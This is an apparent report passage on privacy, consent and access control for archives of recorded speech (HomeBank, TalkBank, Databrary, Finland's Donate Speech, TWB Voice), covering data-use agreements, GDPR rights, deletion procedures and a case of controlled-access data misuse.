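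A two-year-old cannot consent to being recorded or to having the recordings shared. Her parents decide for her, and she may mind when she is 15 and learns that strangers can listen to her potty training. Her parents may also forget about the recorder, and researchers hope they will, because they want to hear how families talk when they don't feel observed. Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues (2020), in *Longform recordings of everyday life*, expect that people who forget the recorder will say things they would not want others to hear.

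Visitors may not know that the child is wearing a recorder. A plumber talking in the kitchen is recorded once the child walks in, and in some places it is illegal to do this without his consent. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, a study of a similar device, reports that 11 to 13 US states require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording. Participants in that study wore a badge that warned people nearby, and the researchers treated anyone who kept talking as having consented. This is weak consent even from someone who reads the badge, and a badge on a toddler is easy to miss.

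Listening to every recording before sharing it is also impractical. HomeBank offers its members about 1,860 long recordings. If they average 12 hours, one person would need about 22,000 hours, or 12 working years, to hear them all once.

### What parents can delete or restrict

Cychosz and colleagues treat the risk to a family as the product of three factors: the chance that a listener can identify the speakers, the sensitivity of what they say, and the chance that their words reach someone who knows them or has power over them. If any factor is close to zero, so is the risk. A day at home is likely to contain something sensitive, and finding every sensitive passage takes too long, so HomeBank has to rely mainly on limiting who listens.

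In a 2018 survey of 210 American parents that Cychosz and colleagues cite, 41% were at least somewhat willing to share audio recordings of their children's daily lives. Telling parents about technical protections, such as distorting the speech, made little difference to their willingness.

The guidance recommends telling parents that they can pause the recorder or take it off at any time. Researchers can also give parents a logbook to note the times of day they want deleted from the recording. According to DARCLE, the research network that HomeBank grew out of, most researchers who use LENA recorders let caregivers ask to have a section or a whole recording removed.

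Removing a section of a recording may not erase every copy of it. When Cychosz and colleagues wrote, the LENA system stored each day in a file that researchers could delete only as a whole. They could cut ten minutes from the audio they extracted, but those minutes stayed in the original file. A parent who asks a researcher to remove a quarrel should know whether the laboratory will keep a copy.

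DARCLE recommends a separate consent form for sharing, with about three choices, including refusal. Cychosz and colleagues suggest letting families choose whether to share with selected research teams, verified researchers or the public. DARCLE sees an advantage in asking after the recording, when families know what happened that day, but warns that parents may then not want to disappoint the researcher.

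Parents should also ask permission from people likely to be recorded at home, and can give visitors a card explaining the device. Cychosz and colleagues tell researchers not to share recordings of third parties without their consent. HomeBank's unchecked recordings are hard to reconcile with that advice, because nobody can know whether every visitor agreed without listening to the recording. Under the stricter rule in Databrary's *Ethical Data Sharing*, the archive shares identifiable recordings only if everyone shown in them has given permission. That rule works for a short video of a mother and baby playing, but it would probably keep out most day-long recordings.

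Cychosz and colleagues and DARCLE both recommend keeping consent forms fairly general, so that a later change in storage or sharing doesn't break a promise. This is prudent, but it suits researchers better than families, who have to give broader consent for access to their private conversations.

DARCLE notes that some countries let people revoke their parents' consent when they come of age, and it advises laboratories to keep contact details for as long as possible. Keeping these details makes withdrawal more practical than it was for the British National Corpus, whose compilers removed names and addresses from the logs. But a grown child can withdraw only if someone has told her that the recording exists. TalkBank's *Access Levels* states that the archive has no plans to destroy its data, so a recording of a toddler could still be available when she is 40.

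Parents also need to know when researchers may have to break confidentiality. Many countries require certain professionals to report suspected child abuse, and a court might demand a recording in an unrelated dispute. A Certificate of Confidentiality from the US National Institutes of Health covers some of TalkBank's data. It lets researchers refuse to identify participants in legal proceedings, unless the participant agrees or a law requires disclosure.

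### Who may listen

HomeBank has been part of TalkBank since 2015. HomeBank's catalogue divides its long recordings as follows:

| Level | Recordings | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 18 | Anyone |
| Members | About 1,860 | Approved researchers and people they supervise |
| Limited | 770 | Researchers who reach an agreement with the contributor |

At least 17 of the 18 public recordings are samples from larger, restricted collections. The archive also has 159 public five-minute segments and offers members more than 44,000 five-second clips for studying when babies cry. Such short clips reveal much less about a family. Cychosz and colleagues describe a project that cut clips of about 0.4 seconds from day-long recordings so that members of the public could help classify the sounds without hearing anyone's conversation.

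To become a member, a researcher emails HomeBank with details of their position and research area, then discusses confidentiality in a brief call. The member should ideally be the most senior researcher who will use the data, and students should apply through their advisers where possible. Everyone needs training in research with human participants. Most American universities provide it, and HomeBank accepts equivalent training from other countries. Applicants without either can pay $64.95 for a certificate or take a free course through Carnegie Mellon University.

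The limited-access recordings include days with Tseltal families, infants in Iran and kindergarten teachers in Michigan. Their contributors decide who can use them, sometimes with an ethics board's involvement.

### How checkers prepare a public recording

VanDam, Warlaumont and colleagues (2018), in *Vetting Manual*, require a trained person to listen to the entire recording and do not recommend leaving the job to software. The listener marks unsuitable passages, using one code for clear cases and another for doubtful ones that colleagues should discuss. A program then removes the marked passages from the audio, and the archive deletes any transcript of them.

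The checkers cut full names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. They also cut anything that might embarrass or defame anyone, including people who are only talked about. The manual's examples include gossip about a neighbour and a call to a clinic about contraception. These rules protect third parties much better than Meta's instructions to its language model, which covered only the speakers.

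First names, cities and minor arguments usually stay in the recordings. The manual asks checkers to consider combinations, such as an unusual first name with a named city, but they may miss one because they cannot know everything a listener might already know about the family. The adults' voices also remain unaltered, so someone who has another recording of a parent, labeled with the parent's name, could try to match the voices.

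Checking recordings for public release is slow. VanDam, Warlaumont and MacWhinney report that only 11 of the 166 recordings in the San Joaquin collection, which come from 56 children, have had the two full checks required. Members can use all 166, although nobody has checked the whole collection for private material. Cychosz and colleagues say embarrassing or damaging passages are fairly rare, but most of these researchers have come across some, so members will probably hear some too.

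### What five agreements require

A data-use agreement gives an archive some control over files after people download them. If the archive learns that someone has broken the agreement, it can demand that they delete the files or refuse them further access.

The promises vary considerably between archives. TalkBank relies on its Ground Rules and *Code of Ethics*. HomeBank members also sign the *Data Use Agreement for Unvetted (Password-protected) Recordings*. New York University's Databrary has its own terms, and so does the Archive of Pittsburgh Language and Speech, in its *Terms of use*.

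| | TalkBank | HomeBank | Databrary | APLS | Bridge2AI Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | The user | The researcher, by signature | The researcher and their institution, by signature | The user | The researcher, by signature |
| Identifying or contacting speakers | Users must stop if they know the speaker | No clause | No identifying; contact not mentioned | Both forbidden | Both forbidden |
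| Passing on copies | Not on the web without the contributor's permission | Only to people the researcher supervises | Forbidden | Privately, to research or teaching collaborators | Outside collaborators need their own agreement |
| Playing clips to an audience | In teaching, with close control | No clause | Only if participants allowed it | In classes, research talks and experiments | No clause |
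| Reporting problems | No clause | Breaches, and passages unfit for the public | Suspected violations | Concerns about anonymity | Breaches and re-identification, immediately |
| Stated sanctions | Loss of membership, public criticism | None, but must delete on request | Loss of access, court order | None for privacy violations | None, but must destroy on request |

In HomeBank's own agreement, researchers promise to protect participants' privacy, but no clause specifically forbids them to identify or contact a family. They must also follow TalkBank's rules, which require a user who happens to know a participant to stop analysing that person's data unless the participant gives permission. That requirement covers accidental recognition, but a plain ban like the Pittsburgh archive's would also cover deliberate attempts to identify a family.

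An agreement's wording also determines whom it protects. CANDOR's ban on identification covers only people in the recordings. Databrary forbids analysing its data, or linking it to other sources, to identify "individuals", which could include a neighbour who isn't in the recordings. Bridge2AI bans uses likely to harm or stigmatise participants, their families or their communities. It is the only one of the five agreements that mentions families, though it also allows commercial research.

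The Pittsburgh archive forbids using its data to create technology for policing or law enforcement. Such a clause might have kept recordings out of some surveillance systems. It might not stop an asylum office from training dialect software, since the office could argue that it decides claims and does not enforce the law.

Playing a clip in a talk can amount to releasing it to the public. Databrary lets participants allow their clips to be shown in talks and lessons, and presenters may then put a video of the talk on YouTube. A parent who agreed while picturing a lecture hall might be surprised to find the clip online. The Pittsburgh archive lets researchers play excerpts to an audience but not share the files with a wider public, which is much closer to what most people would expect.

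### Who could enforce an agreement

Databrary has the strongest enforcement position of the five. Both the researcher and their institution sign the agreement, so a violation involves the university's lawyers as well as the researcher. New York University can end access without notice, and the terms entitle it to seek a court order against an actual or threatened violation.

HomeBank's form has space for only the researcher's signature. The form requires researchers to keep track of copies within their group, report violations by their own or other groups, and delete files if HomeBank or the original researcher asks, for example because a participant has withdrawn consent. These duties are useful, but HomeBank depends on researchers to report themselves and has no obvious way to confirm that they have deleted a file.

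None of the five agreements expressly gives recorded speakers a right to enforce it. Under American contract law, an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit that person. A family could argue that HomeBank's agreement exists to protect participants, but that argument might fail. The family might also have a separate claim under privacy law. TalkBank expects that such claims could arise, and makes people who use videos for other purposes responsible for any legal claims by those shown.

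In practice, a family would do better to complain to the researcher who recorded them, or to that researcher's ethics board, and ask for the recording to be withdrawn. They would first have to find out about the misuse.

### When an applicant lies

TalkBank's code states that the only misuse of its data between 1984 and 2021 was by two graduate students who failed to cite their sources. The archive contacted their advisers. This is good evidence that open abuse is rare, but weak evidence about misuse on private computers, since TalkBank describes no inspections that would uncover it.

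Controlled access can fail, as it did with a much larger American programme, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. The study collected brain scans, test results and DNA from more than 11,000 children, and NIH controls access to the data. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that a small group used the data to produce at least 16 papers claiming biological differences in intelligence between races. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the work as biased and unscientific.

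Most of the group could not have obtained the data themselves. They worked through a management professor at Cleveland State University, who first applied for data from another study of children, in Philadelphia. He said in 2018 that he would study brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. In an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, a collaborator had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race. The professor denies misleading NIH.

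NIH ordered him to stop work on the Philadelphia data in September 2019. About a year later, while still investigating him, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access to its repositories for three years over the Philadelphia data, and the university fired him the following year. He said he had destroyed the data but could not rule out that a collaborator had made a copy.

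In a notice to participants, the ABCD Study confirmed that the people named in the article submitted misleading information and broke the data-use rules, and that NIH withdrew their access. The notice adds that nobody released names, addresses or other details that would identify the children. It describes the ban as continuing into the future, whereas McIntire reports a three-year suspension. McIntire also found that the study's leaders had decided not to tell families about the misuse because they feared that drawing attention to the papers would do more harm. Several families said they should have been told.

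The ABCD data are not recordings of conversation, so the case is not evidence of how easily anyone could recognise a voice. But a ban on identifying participants would not have prevented this harm, because the group had no need to identify anyone. Someone could misuse HomeBank similarly, for example by ranking ethnic groups on how much parents talk to their children. TalkBank discourages such comparisons in its code, but says there that it cannot block their publication. The ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* acknowledges that limits on access cannot prevent people from misinterpreting data.

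McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH's genetic data was improperly released to researchers, used for unapproved purposes or made vulnerable to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, so there was about one known incident for every 1,500 approvals. The true rate is probably higher, because a federal watchdog found that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads properly.

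A phone call like HomeBank's might deter a careless applicant, but probably not one with a prepared cover story. Archives could at least share records of people under investigation. Sharing them might have stopped NIH from approving the second dataset.

### American limits on foreign access

In 2025, the US Justice Department began restricting the transfer of large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, which NIH lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule covers biometric identifiers. *Biometric identifiers* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines these to include voice prints "enrolled in a biometric system" and the templates that the system creates. A database of speaker embeddings linked to known people would fit this definition. An ordinary recording of a family probably would not, though the definition is not entirely clear.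 Information about a child's hearing loss might count separately as health data.

The rule probably has little direct effect on HomeBank. It applies to certain kinds of transaction, including data brokerage, which Georgia Tech's guidance describes as selling data, licensing access or a similar exchange for something of value. HomeBank lists no membership fee and has federal research grants. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's guidance, *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*, the rule exempts transfers under a federal grant but not research without federal funding. An archive that charges for licences, such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, has more reason to check whether the rule applies.

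The rule also exempts data that anyone can lawfully get from an open repository, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* (2025). A dataset like Meta's could therefore remain available in all six countries, while an archive that screens its users might have to refuse people there. The exemption makes some sense as a trade rule, since a ban on selling public data would achieve little, but it gives the least protection to speakers whose recordings are easiest to get.

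A separate NIH ban could matter more. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in the six countries have had no access to NIH's controlled-access repositories since April 4, 2025. The notice does not mention HomeBank or TalkBank. TalkBank uses NIH's term "controlled access" for part of HomeBank, but this does not show that NIH counts it as one of its own repositories. If NIH does, a university in Iran could not obtain the archive's recordings of Iranian infants.

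Such bans also depend on checking who applicants are. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

### Researchers without an institution

Careful screening also shuts out honest people. An independent linguist or a journalist may have no university to sign Databrary's agreement. A student who doubts a published finding may need help from an adviser who has no interest in the dispute. Some institutions do not plan to meet the computer security standards for ABCD data, and ABCD Study's *Data Sharing* reports that an alternative for their researchers was delayed from spring to fall 2026. Such delays make it harder for sceptics to check published findings.

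The archives have tried to make access less work for researchers. HomeBank accepts any researcher in principle and points applicants to free training. TalkBank doesn't require a second ethics review, because the contributor's institution has already approved the research. It also avoids separate agreements with each contributor, partly to limit paperwork. Databrary doesn't require ethics approval for access, teaching or preliminary work, though a researcher's own institution may require it for a study.

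These measures do more to reduce delay than to reduce exclusion. HomeBank could also admit independent researchers whom an existing member agrees to supervise, since its agreement already allows members to share data with people they directly supervise. This would be slower than open download, but a short wait is reasonable for access to recordings of a family's unedited day.

HomeBank is also developing Secure HomeBank, which would let researchers run analyses remotely without receiving the audio. DARCLE's plan for such a system would admit only approved programs that return anonymous results, but it leaves open how to approve them. Outsiders could use the system to check a count of how often parents speak to their children, but not to settle whether a child said "mama" or just babbled, because somebody has to listen to the recording to judge that.

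## Finland's Donate Speech campaign: data protection law written into the licence

People who recorded themselves for Finland's Donate Speech campaign (Lahjoita puhetta) are in a stronger position than families whose recordings are in HomeBank, who depend on an agreement that they did not sign and probably could not enforce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the Donate Speech donors rights against the researchers and companies that obtain their recordings, and the organisers wrote many of the matching duties into the licence.

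### What Finns recorded

The national broadcaster Yle, the state development company Vake and the University of Helsinki launched the campaign on 16 June 2020. They invited anyone who spoke some Finnish to record ordinary speech in a browser or phone app, and planned from the start to share the recordings with companies as well as researchers. According to the Language Bank of Finland's *Donate Speech (Lahjoita puhetta)*, the campaign closed on 6 March 2024 with more than 3,000 hours, short of its goal of 10,000. The Language Bank, an archive that the university coordinates, distributes the recordings.

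Published counts of the donated speech differ. *Donate Speech* (Lindén, Jauhiainen and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly 4,000 hours from more than 25,000 people, though the researchers warn that their usage statistics are incomplete. *Lahjoita puhetta* (Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues, 2022) counts 3,605 hours from 20,890 speakers, treating each phone or browser as one person. About 3,230 hours remained after Moisio and colleagues trimmed silences and set some files aside.

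Donors mostly spoke alone, on themes such as "My dearest pet" and "What's infuriating?". The organisers ruled out group discussion because a single microphone would be too far from some speakers, and several phones would need synchronising. The corpus is therefore of little use for studying turn-taking. It is still relevant to recorded conversation, because donors spoke informally and could easily mention friends and relatives, and because data protection law applies to conversation and monologue alike.

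The typical donor made eight recordings, and the typical recording lasted about 40 seconds, so many people gave around five minutes of speech. The Finnish recordings are undisguised, and Dufour and colleagues needed only 25 seconds of speech to find most speakers even after disguising their voices.

Donors could also state their age group, sex, dialect, education, home town, birthplace and occupation, and could answer the last three in their own words. Lindén and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of answers may fit only a tiny group. If a donor wrote that she was a vet in a municipality of 3,000 people, her neighbours could probably identify her without hearing her voice. The datasets for companies include these answers where donors gave them, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *Donate Speech (puhelahjat)*. A University of Helsinki article was therefore wrong to say that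 people could donate anonymously and that companies would get no data about them beyond the speech.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The Language Bank of Finland's *Privacy Notice or Controller's record of processing activities* classes the corpus as personal data because a user might identify a speaker by combining details in it. The same reasoning applies to almost any unaltered recording of everyday conversation.

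Biometric data is a narrower category. It covers personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. A recording does not become biometric data just by sitting on a disk, and a photograph doesn't either. Suppose a company obtains the vet's recordings:

1. It stores and transcribes them. They are personal data, and the ordinary rules apply.
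2. It computes a speaker embedding so that a speech synthesiser can learn how voices differ. The embedding could single her out, so it may well be biometric data, but the company isn't trying to identify her.
3. It compares the embedding with named podcasts to find out who she is. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data for this purpose unless an exception applies, such as her explicit consent.

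The prohibition depends on the purpose, so the same list of numbers can fall under the ordinary rules in one project and the strict ones in another. A donor can't tell from outside which kind of project is using her voice.

### Why the organisers did not rely on consent

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public-interest task or a legitimate interest. The organisers chose legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use data for a justified aim unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. Lindén and colleagues explain that the public-interest basis was too narrow because companies were also meant to benefit. They considered consent impractical because it has to be specific and people can withdraw it at any time.

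Donors still had to accept a short page of terms before recording. This was closer to what an ethics board means by consent, where someone understands a project and chooses to take part. Lindén and colleagues state that it was not consent to the processing of personal data. The university's right to keep and share the recording afterwards comes from the legal basis for that processing.

The difference between consent and legitimate interest matters when a donor changes her mind. Under the GDPR, she can withdraw consent without giving a reason. If the basis is legitimate interest, she can object "on grounds relating to your particular situation", in the words of the Language Bank of Finland's *Data protection statement*, and the organisation may continue if it shows compelling grounds. The organisers chose legitimate interest partly because it gives donors less control. They softened this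 considerably by offering donors a way to remove their speech, but they did so by choice, and a less careful project might not.

To rely on legitimate interest, the organisers had to weigh their aims against the donors' rights. They followed the Finnish data protection authority's six-step test, which includes checking whether the processing is necessary and what extra safeguards protect people. They also carried out an impact assessment and concluded that, with their safeguards, the risk was not high. Their own data protection officers took part, but an organisation that weighs its own interests against other people's has an incentive to decide in its own favour.

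The arrangement is weakest on sensitive subjects. The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, sex life, religion and politics, and Lindén and colleagues accept that the project would need explicit consent to process it. The organisers say they tried not to collect such information. Yet their themes included "The cursed covid" and "Rated R", and people talking freely about either may well mention an illness or a partner. It would have been safer to ask people who donated speech on those themes for explicit consent.

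The campaign also had a theme for children in school years four to six, and children aged ten and under made a small share of the recordings. Under the GDPR, organisations that rely on legitimate interest must take particular care when the person is a child. Children are less able to judge what a recording might reveal in ten years.

### What the stated purpose covers

The GDPR also requires organisations to say what they want personal data for and not to use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. The organisers said they wanted the data for developing and researching services that understand and produce speech, for language research, and for related higher education. Lindén and colleagues admit that some vagueness is hard to avoid.

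One later project clearly fits. The University of Eastern Finland's *Privacy Notice For Scientific Research Automatic Speech Recognition for Assessing Childrens Speech* (2023) describes software to help speech therapists, who are in short supply in the region. The researchers planned to train it first on the adult recordings, so it would learn Finnish, and then on the children's, so it could transcribe their pronunciation errors faithfully.

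Speaker recognition is a harder case. Moisio and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Lindén's account of the campaign, call it "perhaps the most evident" further use of the corpus. But identifying a speaker differs from understanding or producing speech, and someone who described her dog to help phones cope with spoken Finnish might be surprised to learn she had helped train a voice identification system. The licence doesn't clearly prevent this. It forbids users to identify donors or compare their recordings with others from elsewhere, but engineers could train such a system by comparing the donors with one another. Switchboard's makers at least named speaker identification on their form, and the Finnish organisers should have either named it or excluded it.

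The GDPR is less restrictive for scientific research. Reusing data for research generally counts as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, and researchers may keep the data for longer. They can also have their own legal basis. *Privacy notice Donate Speech Corpus*, from the Munich research group MaiNLP, relies on public-interest research at a state university, a basis that a company could not use.

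### What researchers and companies agree to

Researchers have been able to apply for the corpus since October 2022. The two sets of terms are the Language Bank of Finland's *Resource-specific data protection terms and conditions (puhelahjat)*, for researchers, and the Language Bank of Finland's *General Terms of Speech Material Use (commercial use)*. They differ mainly in these respects:

| | Researchers | Companies |
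|---|---|---|
| Approval | Application with a research plan | Signed contract, lasting ten years |
| Price before tax | Free | Free 35-minute sample; €1,000 for 131 hours; €5,000 for 1,600 hours; €10,000 for everything |
| Permitted use | Only the approved research plan | Developing software that interprets or produces speech |
| Use outside the European Economic Area | Only with a separate licence | Only after agreeing legal safeguards |
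| Proof of deletion | No clause | Must document it and show the Language Bank on request |

Both groups accept the same ban on identifying donors. It is more precise than CANDOR's because it covers checking whether a donor is also the speaker on another recording, even if the check produces no name. Neither group may publish the recordings or give them to any third party except a processor, meaning a contractor that handles data only on the user's instructions. A university can therefore hire a transcription company, but a partner university has to apply for its own copy.

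The terms also ban consumer cloud services, so a student may not keep the recordings in a personal online storage account or upload them to a consumer chatbot. A business service is allowed if the provider signs a data processing contract.

Users must report leaks and tell the Language Bank if they come across rumours, defamatory remarks, details of somebody's private life or accidental recordings. The duty to report such content is the main protection for people whom donors talk about. The organisers asked donors not to give other people's personal data, but nobody edited the recordings for content before release. If a donor complains that a neighbour neglects his cattle, the remark stays in the corpus until a user reports it, and engineers who train software on 3,200 hours of recordings will listen to very little of them.

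There appear to be no reports of harm to donors, but this is limited reassurance because the main published accounts of the corpus date from 2022, when researchers had had little time to use it.

### How a deletion request reaches someone with a copy

Suppose the vet regrets what she said about the neighbour. Under the GDPR and the licence, her request should travel as follows:

1. She contacts the Language Bank and gives the long random code that she received when she donated. The collection system holds no other identifier for her, so if she has lost the code she will have to help staff find the recording some other way, perhaps from its date and theme.
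2. The university decides whether it has to delete the recording, normally within a month. It can refuse if deletion would prevent or seriously impair research. That would be hard to argue here, since five minutes is about 0.003% of the corpus.
3. Staff remove the sound, the transcript and her background answers, and prepare a new version of the corpus.
4. They email the contact person of every licensee. The GDPR separately requires an organisation to tell recipients about a deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
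5. Each licensee promptly deletes the old version, replaces it with the new one and makes sure its processors do the same.

This procedure is possible because the Language Bank knows who has the corpus, whereas Meta cannot know who has its openly licensed recordings. Donors can find out too, because every user has to put a privacy notice online and the Language Bank publishes the links. Each licensee becomes a controller in its own right, an organisation legally responsible for how it uses the data, so the vet could also write to a company directly or complain to the data protection authority. None of the American agreements gives speakers anything comparable.

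Things could still go wrong, for example if the contact person has changed jobs. The Language Bank of Finland was still offering companies version 1 of the complete dataset in May 2025, so it may not have issued a replacement by then. Its *Donate Speech datasets (puhelahjat) for research use* directs all users to a notice headed "Removal requests", which suggests that it may instead tell them which recordings to delete.

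Donate Speech relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so its donors should still have the right to erasure. But the Language Bank's general data protection statement says that this right does not, in principle, apply to data the university controls, because the university performs a public-interest task. A donor who is not a lawyer could easily think this covers Donate Speech and might give up on having a recording erased.

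When the licence ends, a company may keep any trained model from which nobody can restore the recordings, the personal data or the speakers' voices. An ordinary speech recogniser would probably qualify, but a synthesiser that can talk in a speaker's voice would not. The contract sets no test for whether a model qualifies, and initially leaves the company to judge its own.

The neighbour also has rights, because a remark about his cattle is information about him. But he has no code and probably doesn't know that the recording exists.

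### TWB Voice: the same rights with a looser licence

TWB Voice, run by the non-profit CLEAR Global, collects recordings to train speech recognition and relies on contributors' consent. CLEAR Global's *Legal issues* gives contributors the right to object and to ask for deletion wherever they live, which extends European protection to people who would otherwise lack it. When someone withdraws consent, CLEAR Global removes the recordings from its own systems, leaves them out of later releases and contacts known downloaders. It keeps no archived versions of public datasets that contain withdrawn data. This benefits the contributor, but other researchers can't repeat an earlier experiment on exactly the same recordings.

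CLEAR Global's *Downloading data for publishing* explains that the datasets are on Hugging Face, where people have to accept access terms before downloading them. CLEAR Global can track who has accepted the terms. Under those terms, recipients may use the data only to train speech recognition, must respond to deletion requests and must report misuse.

However, the project then supplies the data under CC BY-NC 4.0, the licence Meta chose for Seamless Interaction. Under that licence, people could pass copies to somebody who never accepted the access terms and whom CLEAR Global cannot contact. It is unclear whether the licence or the access terms would prevail. The Finnish ban on passing on copies avoids this problem, but it also requires every new user to apply.

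CLEAR Global is also inconsistent about anonymity. It says its public releases contain nothing that could identify anyone, but it publishes each speaker's voice with their year of birth, gender, country and language variety. Its own legal guidance more accurately treats every voice recording as personal data.

### The 2025 ruling and the proposed new definition

European law has become less certain about data that carries codes in place of names. On 4 September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB, a case about comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors after a Spanish bank failed. The Board passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with the names replaced by codes. Several people complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European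 Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, agreed, but a lower court sided with the Board.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It decided three points, under a regulation for EU bodies that defines personal data as the GDPR does:

- An opinion relates to the person who expresses it, because it reflects that person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key separately, is not automatically personal data for everyone. It depends on whether the particular holder has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use.
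- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the organisation that collects it can do. The Board could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not.

For a recorded voice, the second point probably changes little. A company that receives the vet's recording without her name still has her voice and occupation, and can search the web for her. The ruling could matter more for material that researchers derive from recordings. If a licensee sent a colleague a table of pause lengths, with no sound and with codes in place of speakers' names, the table might be personal data for the licensee but not for the colleague. That would make some of the data that conversation researchers need easier to share.

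In November 2025, the European Commission proposed going further, in a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws intended to reduce costs for business (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the amended definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. Privacy would then depend heavily on each recipient's assessment of its own ability to identify people, and the tests on clinical and disguised recordings show how easily people can underestimate what software will match.

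On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and clarifies the rules on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition was unchanged at that point, and the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

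The Council wants to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result "massive loopholes". Donate Speech would be little affected, since it already relies on legitimate interest and its donors knew they were helping to develop AI. The change would matter much more to people whose voices are online for other reasons.

### Whether this is open data

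Donate Speech is a controlled-access corpus. Users need approval, must keep to a stated purpose and may not share copies. Moisio and colleagues call it "open", but most people understand open data to mean that anyone may use it, change it and pass it on. The corpus is less restrictive than Meta's dataset in one respect, because companies may use it commercially.

Under the GDPR, someone who understands the consequences can agree to the open release of their voice. But a publisher that allows open download cannot promise donors that a deletion request will reach everyone who holds their recording. To release the recordings openly, the Finnish organisers would have had to drop that promise or give up on serving donors who might change their minds.

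Moisio and colleagues partly got round the restriction by releasing, instead of recordings, their code and trained systems that transcribe colloquial Finnish and estimate a speaker's age, gender and dialect. A small firm that can't spend €10,000 on recordings can download the speech recogniser for free. At best, the recogniser got 22% of words wrong, on speech so informal that professional transcribers disagreed with one another about 13 to 20% of the words. The dialect classifier is much weaker, and identified the dialect correctly in about 41% of test recordings. Anyone can download it too, including people who have never agreed to the licence's ban on discriminatory use.
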